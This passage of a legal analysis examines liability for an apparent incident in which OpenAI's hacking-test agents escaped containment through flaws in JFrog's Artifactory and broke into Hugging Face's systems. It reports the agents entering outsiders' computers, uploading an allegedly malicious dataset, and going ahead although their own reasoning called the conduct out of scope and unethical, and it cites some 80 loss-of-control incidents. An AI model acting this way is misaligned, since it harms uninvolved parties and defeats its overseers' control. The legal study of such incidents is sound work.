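- Whether the place is suitable: This factor suits quarries better than computer networks. A victim could argue that a machine with any route to the internet is the wrong place for such a test.
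- Value to the community: Hacking tests show what a model can do before the public gets it. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

The reasonable-care factor is awkward for both sides. OpenAI can argue that a disconnected test would have been safe, but that raises the question of why it did not run one. The same argument from Hugging Face would help its negligence claim but weaken its claim that the activity is abnormally dangerous. A plaintiff can plead both claims in the alternative, though the same evidence will not support both equally well.

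Section 20 of the newer Restatement Third reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common usage. "All actors" presumably includes the vendor, so hacking tests would not qualify if models got out only when vendors wrote careless code. The victim has a better case against the lab if even careful vendors can't avoid such flaws. JFrog's suggestion that no ordinary testing could have found the flaws would therefore help Hugging Face's strict liability claim against OpenAI.

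Judge Richard Posner reasoned similarly in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Under his approach, proof that somebody was careless can count against applying strict liability to an activity. Once an activity qualifies for strict liability, however, section 522 makes a third person's carelessness irrelevant.

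Whether an activity is in common usage depends heavily on how a court describes it. OpenAI would call this one software testing, while Hugging Face would call it setting a frontier model to hack with its safety filters off. California's Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), where poisonous gas from a fumigation seeped into a pharmacy and injured an employee. The court held the fumigator strictly liable because the general public did not use the gas, even though professional fumigators often did. This reasoning favours Hugging Face's description, at least for now. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread as more developers become able to build such models, and under the Restatement Third, common usage would rule out strict liability however great the danger.

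Strict liability may also help a hacked company less than supporters of the doctrine hope. The Restatement rules cover physical harm. Porcaro wants courts to apply them to advanced AI, but concedes that judges have traditionally used them for injuries and property damage rather than stolen data. If a court did not regard Hugging Face's servers as damaged property, the company would probably lose under strict liability as well.

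### Weil's wild-animal analogy

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to keeping a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, its keeper must pay, whatever precautions they took. The same reasoning covers a flaw in a vendor's software, since a bad lock from a reputable locksmith would hardly excuse the keeper. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also argues for strict liability, because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

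Weil argues for strict liability mainly because he thinks negligence is too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat labs the same way, asking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have gone ahead at all. Nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so following best practice may not be enough. A lab that had to pay for harm even when it had followed best practice would have a reason to look for better precautions, or to wait until they existed.

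He thinks labs are better placed than regulators to find those precautions. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that outsiders especially need this protection because, unlike unhappy customers, they cannot take their business elsewhere.

For the largest risks, Weil would add punitive damages, which punish a defendant as well as compensating the victim. A lab can't pay more than it owns, so once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one would cost it no more. He therefore wants courts to charge the lab for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. If there were 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a loss 1,000 times the largest insurable one, but with only ten small accidents, the limit would be ten times.

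The July escape could be one of those smaller accidents. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Even ten times Hugging Face's losses would be tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe, so Weil's plan would probably need a change in the law.

Weil does not claim that courts would reach strict liability by applying existing law mechanically. Quoting his own paper, he writes that frontier development is clearly not in common usage, given the computing power it takes, but that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous "would represent a substantial doctrinal innovation". A more modest version of the analogy might fit the July facts better. At common law, the keeper of an ordinary dog became strictly liable only after learning that the dog was dangerous. By that standard, OpenAI was in a much worse position when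 it restarted its tests in July than when agents first reached the internet in May.

### Objections and the effect on safety tests

Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous things such as guns, because the danger comes from how they are used. That matters for a lab whose customer misuses a model, but it is little help to OpenAI, which was running the models itself.

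Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. He argues that going ahead can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too great, and he quotes Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 case about a dangerous cricket ground that in such circumstances cricket "should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan is probably right about the July escape, since a jury could find that OpenAI should not have restarted the tests. Strict liability would make more difference to a lab that had received no warning.

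The objection about safety testing is more serious. In the invented example of a year of hacking tests, outsiders still faced an expected loss of $100,000 with a second barrier in place. A careful lab would have to pay for that loss under strict liability, but not under negligence. If the tests were worth $60,000 a year to the lab after its other costs, strict liability would lead it to cancel them. That would be sensible if the tests benefited nobody else, because outsiders would lose more than the lab gained. But if the tests also saved the public $500,000 by revealing dangers before a model's release, cancelling them would leave society $460,000 worse off.

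Weil would address this kind of problem by subsidising the useful activity. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for AI development in general would be too crude, and that one for particular abilities would be very hard to administer. A subsidy for safety tests seems more manageable, since a government can at least identify the test it is paying for. The scope of the rule also matters, because a lab that was strictly liable for accidents during testing, but liable only for negligence after release, would have a reason to test less and release sooner.

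Strict liability might remove one reason for labs to avoid testing. Under negligence, a lab's test results can become evidence that it knew about a danger, so it may prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this, because punitive damages would still depend on what the lab knew. He adds that a strictly liable lab would have even more reason to avoid creating evidence that its model caused the harm. These arguments are plausible but mostly theoretical, and they don't establish which rule would lead labs to test more.

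Legislatures could settle some of this with a narrower rule. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face falls far below those thresholds. The bill exempts tooling and infrastructure providers, which would probably include JFrog, but leaves existing negligence claims in place.

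Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, fits the facts more closely. It would hold a developer liable if its AI did something that would be a tort if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the wrong or could reasonably have foreseen it. But the bill seems to be written for cases where the user is an innocent customer, and in July OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

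### The mechanic in Maloney v. Rath

A court unwilling to adopt strict liability could still hold a lab liable for a vendor's carelessness. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and her car collided with Kathleen Maloney's, which was stopped ahead of her in a left-turn lane. Three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. He had also inspected the car two weeks before the accident, following another collision. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault.

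Maloney asked the court to hold drivers strictly liable for brake failure. Chief Justice Traynor refused, although he acknowledged growing dissatisfaction with negligence as a way of compensating accident victims. Many crashes have several causes, such as a failed brake and a failed stoplight. He did not think the court could announce strict liability without working out who would owe what to whom, and he left that to the legislature.

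Rath still lost, because California's Vehicle Code required working brakes and Traynor held that a driver could not delegate the duty to take reasonable care of them. He explained that the driver gets the main benefit of the car, chooses the mechanic, can demand an indemnity from the mechanic, and can insure against the risk. The same reasons apply to OpenAI, which ran the tests for its own benefit and chose Artifactory, although whether it could have obtained a useful indemnity from JFrog depends on their contract.

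Traynor also relied on two sections of the Restatement Second, but containment fits them less well. Section 423 covers activities that threaten "a grave risk of serious bodily harm or death" unless someone maintains the equipment carefully. Running a model that could attack a hospital might qualify, but a court that looked mainly at the theft of test answers would probably disagree. Section 424 applies when a statute or regulation requires specified safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight. But it lets developers choose most of their own safeguards, whereas the Vehicle Code plainly required brakes.

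Even if containment is a non-delegable duty, the victim has to prove that somebody was negligent. In *Clark v. Dziabas*, a companion case about defective brakes, the Supreme Court of California (1968) gave the owner a chance to show that the defect had existed before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. If both were true, neither he nor his mechanics had been negligent, and he had not breached his duty.

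That exception could well protect OpenAI. Flaws in a finished software product are more like a car's factory defect than a mechanic's bad repair, and OpenAI could not reasonably have been expected to find them by inspection. Even if JFrog had written the code carelessly, OpenAI might not be liable. *Maloney* would fit better if the lab had hired a company to build, run or maintain the containment system, as Rath had hired her mechanic.

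## Lawsuits under computer-access and public nuisance law

A hacked company may lose both negligence and strict liability claims if a court decides that nobody damaged its property. Computer-access statutes avoid this problem because lawmakers wrote them for break-ins and let victims recover the cost of investigating them. But the company must prove that the defendant intended the entry or knew about it. OpenAI says its staff did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until July 20, a week after it ended.

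Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first of two suits over the escape in San Francisco Superior Court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second. Hugging Face is not a party to either suit, and neither plaintiff asks for damages on its behalf.

| | LASST | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 29, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
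| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | The same two, plus up to 100 unnamed defendants |
| Main legal grounds | Unfair competition, based on California's computer-access statute | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Relief sought | Injunction and lawyers' fees | Abatement of the nuisance, injunction and civil penalties |
| Is JFrog a defendant? | No | No |

### How a nonprofit can sue over someone else's break-in

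California's computer-access statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, lets only the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue. LASST is neither, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a violation of almost any other law can count as an unlawful practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action.

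A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property of its own. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. But the court did not count time spent preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that some of LASST's hours went to preparing the lawsuit, or that explaining AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

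LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair, whether or not it was unlawful. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the group's argument that OpenAI makes others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. LASST also alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The argument about costs is sound, but it is less clear that a court would call this unfair competition, because California judges have never settled on one test of unfairness.

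LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through its agents. Such an order might achieve little, because it would not have prevented the July break-in if OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. LASST has also asked for a ban on knowingly using unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. That ban would be more useful because it could cover the way OpenAI runs its tests.

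To show that a court order is necessary, LASST lists other hacks that came to light after July. They include an attack in May on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident and that it has taken steps in response, but it calls the suit "completely without merit".

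### What Hugging Face could recover under section 502

LASST alleges three violations of section 502. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing someone else to do so, of taking or using data from them, and of introducing a "computer contaminant". A computer contaminant is a set of instructions designed to alter, damage or transmit information without the owner's permission. LASST is probably referring to a malicious dataset, mentioned in Bot Mutiny, that agents allegedly uploaded.

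Hugging Face could bring the same claims directly and ask for damages. Section 502 covers the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered, damaged or deleted anything, even if nothing was. Suppose a hacked company spends $200,000 on rebuilding machines, $500,000 on investigating them and $300,000 on checking other machines that turn out to be untouched. In negligence, the company would probably recover nothing if its servers did not count as damaged property. If they did, it would recover $700,000, and the remaining $300,000 would be doubtful. Under section 502, it could claim the full $1 million.

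A successful plaintiff can also ask for its lawyers' fees, and for punitive damages if the violation was wilful and the defendant acted with malice, fraud or oppression. The deadline to sue is three years from the act or its discovery, so Hugging Face has until July 2029.

### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

Under the Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't realise that the conduct is illegal. The relevant fact here is that OpenAI's agents were entering computers that belonged to someone else. OpenAI therefore would not help its case by showing that it thought the test was lawful.

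According to Lotz, LASST offers two ways to prove this, alleging that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

To support the first allegation, LASST cites the research nonprofit METR's own report on the incident, published in August, which includes reasoning in which agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". LASST also quotes an OpenAI blog post in which another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written those words on the job, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the company's, but no settled rule does the same for software. A judge would have to decide whether a model's written reasoning amounts to knowledge and, if so, whether to attribute that knowledge to OpenAI. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic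 Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

The second allegation concerns what people did, so it requires no new law, but the facts are harder to establish. OpenAI's staff knew about the trouble in May and June when they restarted the tests. LASST argues that the company "straightforwardly violated California law", as quoted by Law360.

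OpenAI's best reply is that knowing about an earlier escape is different from knowing about a break-in at Hugging Face. Knowing that an agent had reached the public internet would not be enough either, because anyone may visit a public website. In the earlier invented example, a lab restarts its tests believing there is a 30% chance of an escape. The lab may well be reckless, but it does not know that an escape will happen. If an escape follows and the lab's monitoring misses it, the lab still doesn't know about it.

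In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires proof that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court said recklessness was not enough. A California judge need not use the same test for section 502, but LASST may have to meet a similar standard. Before the restart, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. Those steps suggest that it was not trying to stay ignorant.

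The public evidence suggests that OpenAI acted carelessly rather than knowingly. But if internal messages show that someone at OpenAI saw between July 9 and July 13 that agents were inside another company's systems and let them continue, the claim under section 502 would become strong.

### What section 1714.46 takes away from the lab

Assembly Bill 316 took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on it to preempt the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

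The section expressly allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or company. OpenAI can therefore argue that JFrog's flaw let the agents out, that nobody could have foreseen the flaw, and that JFrog should bear part of the blame.

These arguments are sometimes hard to separate from the forbidden one. Evidence that no model had ever behaved this way is relevant to foreseeability, but defendants could also use it to argue that the AI acted on its own. Judges will probably allow it to show what OpenAI's staff could have expected, while telling jurors that the agents' independence is no excuse.

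The requirement to prove knowledge under section 502 poses a harder problem, because it is part of the plaintiff's case and section 1714.46 only stops a lab from using its AI's autonomy as a defence. OpenAI could say that it isn't blaming the AI, only denying that anyone at the company knew. LASST would answer that this is the forbidden defence in other words, and that a developer could defeat the legislature's purpose simply by not watching its agents. OpenAI seems to have the better reading of the text, because nothing in section 1714.46 treats an agent's knowledge as the lab's.

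Section 1714.46 also fits Hugging Face's situation better than LASST's. It applies when AI has allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that LASST lost staff time because it chose to hold briefings. JFrog did not develop, modify or use the models that escaped, so if Hugging Face sued it, the section would probably not stop JFrog from blaming the agents.

### The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

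The federal counterpart to section 502 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is mainly a criminal statute, but section 1030(g) lets a victim sue. Hugging Face would have to prove four things:

1. OpenAI intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected.
2. The access had a result that the Act forbids, such as obtaining information or recklessly causing damage.
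3. Hugging Face suffered damage or loss because of the violation. Damage includes any impairment of the integrity of a system. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the break-in, assessing the damage and restoring the system.
4. The losses came to at least $5,000 within one year. This threshold does not apply if the conduct interfered with medical care, injured someone, threatened public health or safety, or damaged certain US government computers.

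It would also have to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, which means by July 2028.

Hugging Face would easily meet the $5,000 threshold, since ten hours of an outside specialist's work at $500 an hour would be enough. A smaller victim, such as the Modal customer, might have to keep careful records of its staff time to show that it met the threshold.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. It is also stricter than California's section 502 in one respect, because section 502 covers someone who causes a computer "to be accessed", while the main federal provisions refer to a person who accesses it.

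In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a possible claim for victims under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a lab may have been reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it a connection to the outside. Such a test can fairly be called reckless, but recklessness in this provision concerns the damage. The access still has to be intentional, and a lab that carelessly lets its model out has not obviously intended the model to enter anyone's computer.

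Cohen and colleagues support their view with *United States v. Morris* (1991), but the case helps victims less than it first appears. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. The appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage, holding that he needed to intend only the access. However, Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers and misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI built an environment that was supposed to keep its agents in.

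They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), where a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars. Both cases show that a defendant who deliberately enters a computer can be liable for unexpected damage, but neither involved an accidental entry.

Hugging Face could instead argue that OpenAI intended its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and that this intent transfers. Tort law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another. For example, someone who throws a stone at one person and hits a bystander has committed battery against the bystander. But the thrower set out to do something wrongful, whereas OpenAI's intended targets were practice systems that it had permission to attack, so there may have been no wrongful intent to transfer.

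A second possibility is that OpenAI was substantially certain its agents would break into somebody's system, which tort law treats as intending the break-in. The warnings of May and June gave OpenAI reason to think an escape was more likely, but showing that it considered one almost inevitable would take much more evidence.

When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent under the Act if an AI system carries out the intrusion. They advise labs to record every decision to remove a safeguard and the reasons for it, because a lab can use a documented assessment to answer an accusation of recklessness. But such a record, like a lab's test results, can also become evidence against the lab.

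Federal prosecutors also have a reason to test the question. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Prosecutors would face the same problem with intent, which they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

### A sentence in the Act that protects software makers

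The last sentence of section 1030(g) bars civil claims under that subsection for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added it in 2001, two years after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion with laptop buyers who had sued under the Act over a faulty disk-drive component.

The sentence plainly protects JFrog. Hugging Face could not use the Act to claim that JFrog had written Artifactory carelessly, and JFrog did not enter Hugging Face's computers itself. The protection covers only claims under the Act, so it does not block an ordinary tort claim against a vendor.

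OpenAI might try to use the same sentence, because an AI model is software and much of the criticism concerns how OpenAI trained and tested its models. If Hugging Face complained only that the prototype had been too persistent, OpenAI could call it a claim for negligent design. Hugging Face could avoid this by basing its claim on the break-in and the decision to run the test, neither of which is design or manufacture. But the more Hugging Face relied on carelessness to make up for missing evidence of intent, the stronger OpenAI's objection would become.

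### The Attorney General's public nuisance claim

Bonta's suit avoids the question of who accessed what. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it did so. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test such models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment".

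A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. In California the interference must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable when weighed against the social value of the defendant's conduct. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it.

The closest modern precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses. The companies later settled for $305 million. They were liable because they had promoted the paint for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous, even if they did not know which houses or children it would harm. Bonta would likewise have to show that OpenAI knew its tests were hazardous, but not that it knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. The warnings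 of May and June are much better evidence that OpenAI knew about the hazard than that it knew about the break-in.

OpenAI can reply that a handful of hacked companies is not a community. Most internet users noticed nothing in July. Bonta answers that the tests threaten any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. Courts have long been willing to treat stored explosives as a nuisance before they go off, so a serious threat can be enough. But judges in other states have been wary of extending public nuisance law to new industries. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

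Much may therefore depend on how often OpenAI's agents escape containment. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) reproduces a CNBC report in which he describes 80 incidents involving loss of control and access to outsiders' networks and websites. The number would be strong evidence of a continuing hazard if most of the incidents resembled July's, but some may have been much milder, such as an agent opening a public web page that the rules put off limits. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details that would show how serious the incidents were, and accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than published material.

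OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He added that the company takes the problem seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He did not address the figure of 80 in the statement. His main complaint, about fairness, is reasonable given the break-ins by other labs' models, but it is a risky legal argument because OpenAI can hardly say that the problem was unforeseeable if every major lab knew about it.

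Bonta also seeks to hold OpenAI liable for unfair competition. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, in secure environments, when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Under California law, a statement can be a fraudulent business practice if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. Blaming a flaw in JFrog's product would be a weak defense to that claim, particularly for anything OpenAI said after it learned of the June compromise.

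Barmann writes that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which go to public funds and not to Hugging Face. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 for eighty incidents, or $42.5 million if the court counted each of the roughly 17,000 agent actions that Hugging Face logged. Counting misleading statements by the number of people who received them could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated largely this way.

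Florida has also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, but it sued in June, before the break-in. The suit concerns the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state, according to the privacy group EPIC. On September 28 Florida's attorney general asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

### Why JFrog is not a defendant

Bonta could still add JFrog, because California lets a plaintiff sue unnamed defendants and identify them later, but he has shown no sign of wanting to. In his complaint, he groups the 100 unnamed defendants with the two OpenAI entities under the name "OpenAI", and he blames OpenAI for using a weak test environment.

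OpenAI is a more useful defendant than JFrog for what the two plaintiffs want. A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while an order against JFrog would at most produce better package software. OpenAI gains little in these cases from section 1714.46, which lets it blame others, because comparative fault reduces damages and neither plaintiff is seeking any. The flaw in JFrog's software could still help OpenAI argue that it did not foresee the escape.

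If Hugging Face sued for damages, it would have a reason to name JFrog as a second source of money, especially if it could not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The claim against JFrog would have to rest on ordinary tort law, because the federal Act excludes claims for negligent design and section 502 requires knowledge.

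## The victim's claim against the software vendor

In the United States, third parties have rarely recovered damages from the makers of flawed software, and most of the exceptions involve injuries. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites lawsuits over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection, both of which courts allowed to proceed. If a flaw costs people only money, he writes, its maker faces "essentially no liability", mainly because of the economic loss rule. According to *Improving Cybersecurity By Applying Consumer Protection Laws to Software*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the maker of badly written flight software may have to pay for a plane crash, but a maker whose flaw leads to a major cyberattack almost never pays.

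Hugging Face would have an advantage over JFrog's customers because it never agreed to the licence for OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. Software licences usually limit the vendor's liability, and courts usually enforce those limits against customers. The federal bar on negligent-design claims would not stop Hugging Face either. But it would still have to show that JFrog carelessly breached a duty to it, or that Artifactory was a defective product. Either way, it would probably also need a court to treat its hacked servers as damaged property.

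### Whether a vendor owes care to outsiders

California judges presume a duty of care when a company's own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. When a company is accused of failing to protect someone from a third party, they usually also require a special relationship, meaning that one side depends on the other for protection. The California Supreme Court explained the difference in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who abused young athletes.

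Hugging Face would say that JFrog created the risk by selling software with a security flaw. JFrog would reply that the flaw harmed nobody until OpenAI's agents exploited it, and Musser makes a similar point about security flaws in general. But a broken lock is also harmless until somebody takes advantage of it, and a locksmith who carelessly installs one has helped create the risk of a burglary rather than merely failed to prevent one.

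If a court accepted JFrog's description, Hugging Face would need to show that JFrog owed it one of the rare duties to guard against other people's wrongdoing. Musser traces a landlord's duty of this kind to *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), where a landlord stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about repeated assaults in the building's common areas. The court tied the duty to that specific knowledge. JFrog may not have known that anyone was testing a hacking model behind Artifactory, but it says it had already worked "shoulder-to-shoulder" with OpenAI's security staff and its red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses. A victim's lawyer would want to know what those teams had told JFrog about the tests.

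The most helpful decision for victims is *In re Accellion, Inc. Data Breach Litigation*, issued in 2024 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Accellion sold a product for sending large files securely, and its customers included banks and government agencies. In December 2020 and January 2021, hackers exploited flaws in the nearly 20-year-old product and exposed millions of people's personal information. The court let those people sue Accellion for negligence, although they had never dealt with the company. It applied four factors that California judges use to identify a special relationship, and Hugging Face would have a weaker case on two of them.

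| Factor | People whose data Accellion's product carried | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Could do nothing to secure the data themselves | Could not secure Artifactory, but ran its own defences |
| Control | Only Accellion could patch its product | Only JFrog could patch Artifactory |
| Limited group | People whose information passed through the product | Potentially anyone with a computer on the internet |
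| Benefit to the vendor | Accellion sold the product commercially | JFrog sells Artifactory commercially |

The size of the group of possible victims is probably the bigger problem, because nobody could have listed the companies that an escaped model might attack. Accellion's customers, by contrast, could work out whose files they had sent.

Even the Accellion plaintiffs have won little so far. In September 2025 the court let groups of them sue together for nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without compensating for it (Kilpatrick, *California federal court certifies customer-specific data breach litigation subclasses seeking nominal damages*, 2025). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the court rejected several ways of calculating real losses across the group, including time spent guarding against identity theft and the cost of credit monitoring. In July 2026, Mealey's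 reported in *Motion To Modify Class Certification Denied In Data Breach Class Action* that the judge had refused to change the order. Hugging Face would find its losses easier to prove because it is one company with its own invoices.

A California appeals court was much less sympathetic to strangers in *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime on his iPhone had hit a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. The family argued that Apple should have made FaceTime unusable at driving speed. The court held that Apple owed them no duty, partly because the driver's conduct was much more closely connected to the crash. If the family had no claim even after a child's death, a hacked company may not have one either. But its case differs because Artifactory had a flaw that let users do things they should not have been able to do, whereas FaceTime had worked as Apple intended.

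These decisions stem from a fear of unlimited liability. In 2017, Russian state hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to accounting software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. The malware caused roughly $10 billion in damage worldwide, and Musser thinks Linkos almost certainly could not have prevented it. He would let people recover their financial losses from a careless software maker only if they had a contract with it or something close to one, much as clients can sue a careless accountant. Under that rule, OpenAI could sue JFrog but Hugging Face could not. This would keep vendors solvent, but people who had no chance to negotiate with them or choose another product would bear their own financial losses.

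### What a careful vendor does before and after a report

If a court did find a duty, JFrog would want the jury to judge its conduct by how quickly it repaired its product. In July, JFrog warned that a vendor who leaves a reported flaw unaddressed for weeks is helping attackers, and in August it called remediation speed "the leading security factor".

JFrog's record on repair speed is mixed. A public fix that seems to match OpenAI's July 6 report came nine days later, well within the 90 days that security researchers commonly give vendors. Other fixes took longer to appear, though it isn't clear when JFrog learned of each flaw. But repair speed hardly matters for Hugging Face's claim. The agents got out again on July 8 through a separate flaw, which JFrog couldn't have patched because nobody had reported it.

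Hugging Face would therefore have to find fault with what JFrog did before July. A careful vendor designs its product so that one mistake does not give an intruder control of everything, reviews and tests the code, and ships it with safe settings. JFrog advises customers to "assume that any accessible resource will be found and used", and a victim could reasonably ask whether JFrog designed Artifactory on the same assumption. The default settings help JFrog, since Anonymous Access was off unless the customer turned it on. Judging whether JFrog's design and testing were adequate would require internal records that are not public.

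### The proposed tort of negligent enablement

In 2005 Michael Rustad, a law professor, and Thomas Koenig, a sociologist, proposed a new tort called negligent enablement of cybercrime. It would make vendors liable when their carelessly made products let criminals exploit known vulnerabilities. They argued that the software industry had used one-sided licences to shift losses from insecure products onto users, and that contract law offered them no real remedy. In a later article, they extended the idea to companies that hold sensitive personal data, and wanted courts to apply Hand's formula to those companies' security.

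Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, similarly argues for holding vendors partly accountable. It compares insecure software to a public health crisis because a single vulnerability can compromise countless computers. The potential scale of harm is a good reason to want vendors to be careful, but it also makes judges worry that liability would bankrupt them.

No American appeals court appears to have adopted the tort. South Carolina's Supreme Court had already rejected a similar one in *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003). An impostor had obtained credit cards in a man's name, and the man sued the banks for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud". The court held that the banks owed him no duty because he was not their customer. *Accellion* comes closer to what Rustad and Koenig wanted, but the judge relied on California's existing law on special relationships.

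Even if a court adopted the tort, it would fit the July escape badly. Rustad and Koenig were concerned with known vulnerabilities, and JFrog did not know about this one. It's also unclear who the cybercriminal would be. The agents are not legal persons, and OpenAI probably lacked the intent required for a hacking offence.

### Software as a product

Product liability would suit a stranger better, because the victim need not have bought or used the product and may not have to prove carelessness. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and the car ran into oncoming traffic. The Supreme Court of California let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers, because buyers can choose a reputable maker and inspect the product.

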